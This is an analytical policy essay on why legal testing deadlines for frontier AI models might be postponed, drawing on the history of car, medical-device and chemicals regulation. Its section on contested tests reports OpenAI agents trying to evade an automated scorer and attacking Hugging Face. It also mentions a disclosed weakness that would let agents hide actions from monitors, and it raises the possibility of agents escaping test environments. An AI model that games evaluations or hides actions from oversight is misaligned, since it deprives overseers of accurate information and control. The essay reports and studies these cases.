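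Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

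Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports. But the rise does not measure what investors thought of the delay, because funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* describes unease among some customers after the two companies' earlier pledges to slow down.

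These delays weaken the argument that a legal testing date would halt an industry, and they give developers a reason to want such a date. OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A common date would reduce that disadvantage. The developer furthest behind would still gain from a postponement, as the slowest carmaker did in the 1970s.

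### General capability and contested tests

A device maker states what its product is for, and the notified body checks it against that purpose. A frontier model has no fixed purpose, since the same model can draft a lease, plan an experiment and break into a server. Lawmakers therefore have to choose which dangers developers must test for, and companies can dispute every choice, which makes postponement more likely.

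The lack of mature tests makes postponement even more likely. Engineers argued about how to project car exhaust measurements to 50,000 miles, but a car could not respond to being tested, whereas an AI model can. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them. Investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked. One incident can't show how often models recognise tests, but it does show that a score may partly reflect the model's response to being scored.

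Evaluators can look for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable (InfoCom). In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

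Tests also become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, because its scores no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* gives Anthropic's figures for the length of task its models can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could complete four-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than two years later, can complete 12-hour tasks. A test of one-hour tasks would have been far too hard for the first model and too easy for the second.

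Developers have not agreed on a measure of general capability either. OpenAI proposes to base safety thresholds on perplexity (how well a model predicts the next part of a text) combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them (InfoCom).

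A more flexible approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to write one before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, a later stage of training. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

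Disagreement over how to test models is the feature of AI most likely to cause a postponement, because a company can challenge a test in court as well as in the legislature. A badly specified crash dummy was enough to stop the airbag rule in 1972, but once NHTSA had fixed the specification, it still worked for later cars. Evaluators of AI models may have to replace their tests with every generation of models.

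### The supply of evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and training data. METR will run two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR had also recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, so two of the leading developers already depend on the same small nonprofit.

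According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developer and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour.

Six people working for four months do 24 person-months of work. If a law required that much work for each model, and five developers each released three models a year, evaluation would take 360 person-months a year, or 30 people working full time. Thirty people is a small workforce compared with the staff of Europe's 53 notified bodies. But few people have the skills for this work, and developers compete to hire them.

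Time may be a bigger problem than staff. A four-month assessment that began when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra would still have been under way when it released GPT-6.2. Evaluators would have to start during training, as the new agreements allow, and finish by checking what changed in the last few weeks.

The agreements also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

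The shortage of evaluators makes postponement more likely for any requirement that depends on an outside assessment, as the shortage of notified bodies did for medical devices.

### When developers promise to hold back a model

A law can avoid both problems by requiring developers to follow their own safety frameworks, as California's does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 such frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A good framework states which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires, and commits the company to pause development or release if it cannot provide them.

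The frameworks scored between 8 percent (Cohere) and 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several companies judged their own risk relative to their competitors', which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Most made almost no commitment to look for dangers not yet identified.

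Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written rather than what they did, and many of the scores required judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, so a company with a weakly worded framework may still be cautious. But weak wording makes that caution hard to enforce, because it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under California's law. Vague frameworks make a law more likely to take effect on time, because nearly any developer can comply, but they also reduce how much the public gains from the law.

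### Updates, internal use and open weights

Developers replace models much faster than manufacturers replace medical devices. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. An exemption for models already on sale would therefore lose most of its value within months, so developers have less to gain from a postponement than device makers had. But a regulator must decide which updates need a new assessment, and late guidance on this would give developers a reason to ask for more time. Overall, frequent updates probably don't change the odds of a postponement much.

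Developers also use their models before anyone can buy them. OpenAI treats use by its own employees as a separate stage between research and public release, and requires a safety review before each stage. Employees can give a model access to the internet, internal messages and company code. If the law requires tests only before public release, a developer can keep using a model in its own research while waiting to release it. The wait then hurts the developer less, so a postponement of the requirement is less likely.

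A duty to test before internal use would be harder to keep on schedule, because it would slow the development of the next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Safety research is exempt, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research.

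Courts may rule on internal use before Congress legislates on it. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro).

Delay is more harmful for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall or repair a model once it has published the weights. An untested model released during a postponement would stay available after the rule took effect. This is a reason to keep the original date, but open-weight developers may also press harder for postponement, because they often earn little from each release and cannot promise to monitor users or add safeguards later. Postponement is therefore probably more likely for these models.

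### Rivalry between states

Foreign carmakers had to meet the same American limits as Ford and General Motors, but a foreign AI model may be available online whether or not it has met American rules. Governments also see AI as a source of military power. These differences make postponement of the requirements more likely, because opponents can argue that any wait before release would help a rival country.

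Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, Anthropic's six-week delay used up between 12 and 23 percent of that lead, and a 90-day review after each model was finished would use up a quarter to a half. Each model would arrive 90 days later than it otherwise would, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next unless the review also held up work on its successor.

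Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead concludes from the short lead that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, because he thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. On this view, a domestic testing rule is too weak, and postponing it would not help solve the underlying problem.

### Delay measured in model time

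A postponement of a given length lets through more change in AI than it would in most other products. One way to estimate how much is to use the length of task that models can complete:

growth during the delay = 2^(length of delay ÷ doubling time)

METR estimated in March 2025 that this length was doubling every seven months. In June 2026, Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during different delays.

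| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks, as in Anthropic's training delay | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 months, as for the EU's high-risk AI products | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 16 months, as for the EU's listed high-risk uses | 4.9 times | 16 times |

Suppose a testing rule was due to take effect when the best model could do tasks that take a person 12 hours, and lawmakers postponed it by 16 months. By the time the rule took effect, the best model could do tasks that take a person about seven working days if progress followed the slower rate, or 24 working days if it followed the faster one.

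These figures are rough. The two Claude models mentioned earlier imply a doubling time of about three months, which would mean roughly 37-fold growth over 16 months. METR's measure counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, which is too unreliable for many purposes. The measure also relies on well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and evaluators have few very long tasks to test with. Anthropic also warned that unknown bottlenecks could slow progress.

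METR's review of Anthropic gives some independent support for the faster rate. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI itself. But a model that can do tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as dangerous.

A rule that starts early risks testing for the wrong thing. Lawmakers who wrote detailed tests in March 2024, when the best Claude model managed four-minute tasks, might have focused on harmful answers to single questions. They would probably not have required a test of whether hundreds of agents could work together to escape a test environment. Companies would then have spent money passing outdated tests, and a pass might have reassured the public without good reason.

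But waiting doesn't solve this problem if models keep changing. If a good test takes a year to write, and the tasks models can complete become eight times as long in that year, the test may be out of date by the time it's ready. A postponement helps only if someone uses the extra time to improve the tests. Lawmakers can instead set the date and the duty to test in the statute and let an agency update the tests.

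Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* also argues against waiting for better evidence. California passed its transparency law almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, while Amodei expected very powerful AI within one or two years. If lawmakers start with transparency, they may not add binding rules in time.

### Writing a rule before knowing what safety research can do

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that must write a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard of humans permanently losing control of AI below a ceiling. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

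In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, the final model without safety knowledge has a hazard of 2.82 a month from operation alone. The hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. The ceiling is 0.0492, about 57 times lower, so S must be at least ln 57, or about 4.05.

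If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, S grows by about 0.236 a month at Gan's baseline productivity and reaches 4.05 in 17.2 months. Development at full speed takes 18 months, and the second promise allows 12 more, so the limit is 30 months. If safety research is half as productive, S takes 34 months to reach 4.05, and no rule can satisfy both promises. Satisfying both requires productivity of at least 57 percent of the baseline (17.2 ÷ 30).

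That is a minimum, since the developer also needs computing power to build its models. Gan therefore describes a workable plan in which the developer does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same path uses an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research.

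This plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the baseline. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan cannot say whether any plan would work.

The regulator could instead fix how much computing power goes to each use. Development dates would then be predictable, but the risk would depend on how productive safety research turned out to be. A hazard ceiling makes the risk predictable, but it delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the baseline, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the fixed-allocation rules raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world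 spends longer with each dangerous model.

The scenario's numbers are mostly judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, compared with 75 percent in the scenario. A lower figure would not change the 57 and 69 percent thresholds, because Gan scales the ceiling to match. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys, that someone can measure the hazard, and that what researchers learn from early models fully protects against later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the plan requires productivity above the baseline, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

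The model does not include a legislature that could postpone a rule, but it suggests how a deadline might fail. If lawmakers promise both safe models and short delays, developers may find they cannot deliver both and ask for relief. Lawmakers could prepare for this by deciding in advance which promise to relax.

### Dates that could survive pressure

Earlier laws offer four designs that might make a date harder to postpone. The third column adapts each one to frontier models.

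| Design | Earlier example | Possible version for frontier models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered duties | Chemicals registration in 2010, 2013 and 2018 | Publish a framework at once, keep test records after six months, and have an outside evaluation after 18 | Lawmakers can still postpone the last and hardest duty |
| Conditional extension | Medical devices in 2023 | 90 more days for a developer that has hired an evaluator and handed over its test data | Shows only that work has begun |
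| Interim limits | Car emissions in 1975 | Release only to approved partners until the full tests are ready | Can last for years |
| Default if standards are late | "Hammer" provisions in US statutes | The agency's draft tests become binding | A harsh default invites repeal |

Staggering the dates on which duties take effect best protects the easy requirements from postponement, because a dispute about tests need not delay the whole law. The outside evaluation could still be postponed, as could the Illinois audits.

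Conditional extensions suit an industry with few firms, because officials can check each application. They should also be short, because at the faster rate task length grows by a factor of about 1.7 during a 90-day extension and by a factor of 16 during a 16-month postponement. Lawmakers could require the developer to show progress before each renewal, a requirement the EU did not impose for medical devices after September 2024.

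Interim limits preserve part of a rule's benefit while the full rule is delayed, as the 1975 emission limits did. Releasing a model only to approved partners could work similarly, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have already done it. Developers would lose sales while access was restricted, so they would want the full tests to be ready soon.

The default rule before standards are ready matters most if the regulator is late, as it was with the EU's high-risk AI rules. If companies have no duties until then, they gain from every delay. If nobody may release a model until then, developers have good reason to help finish the standards, but they and their customers also have good reason to demand repeal. Making the agency's draft tests binding avoids both extremes, provided the agency has published a draft.

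Lawmakers could also make each developer's own framework binding by default. The frameworks are so vague that this would achieve little unless the statute set minimum contents, such as the dangers to test for, the results that stop a release, and who decides. The statute would also need to specify how a release can resume. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified when a stopped system could start again.

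Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold (InfoCom). This duty would have no calendar date for lawmakers to postpone, but they could raise the threshold, which would have much the same effect and attract less attention. Developers could also dispute whether a model had crossed the threshold, particularly if it relied on perplexity figures that only the developer could check.
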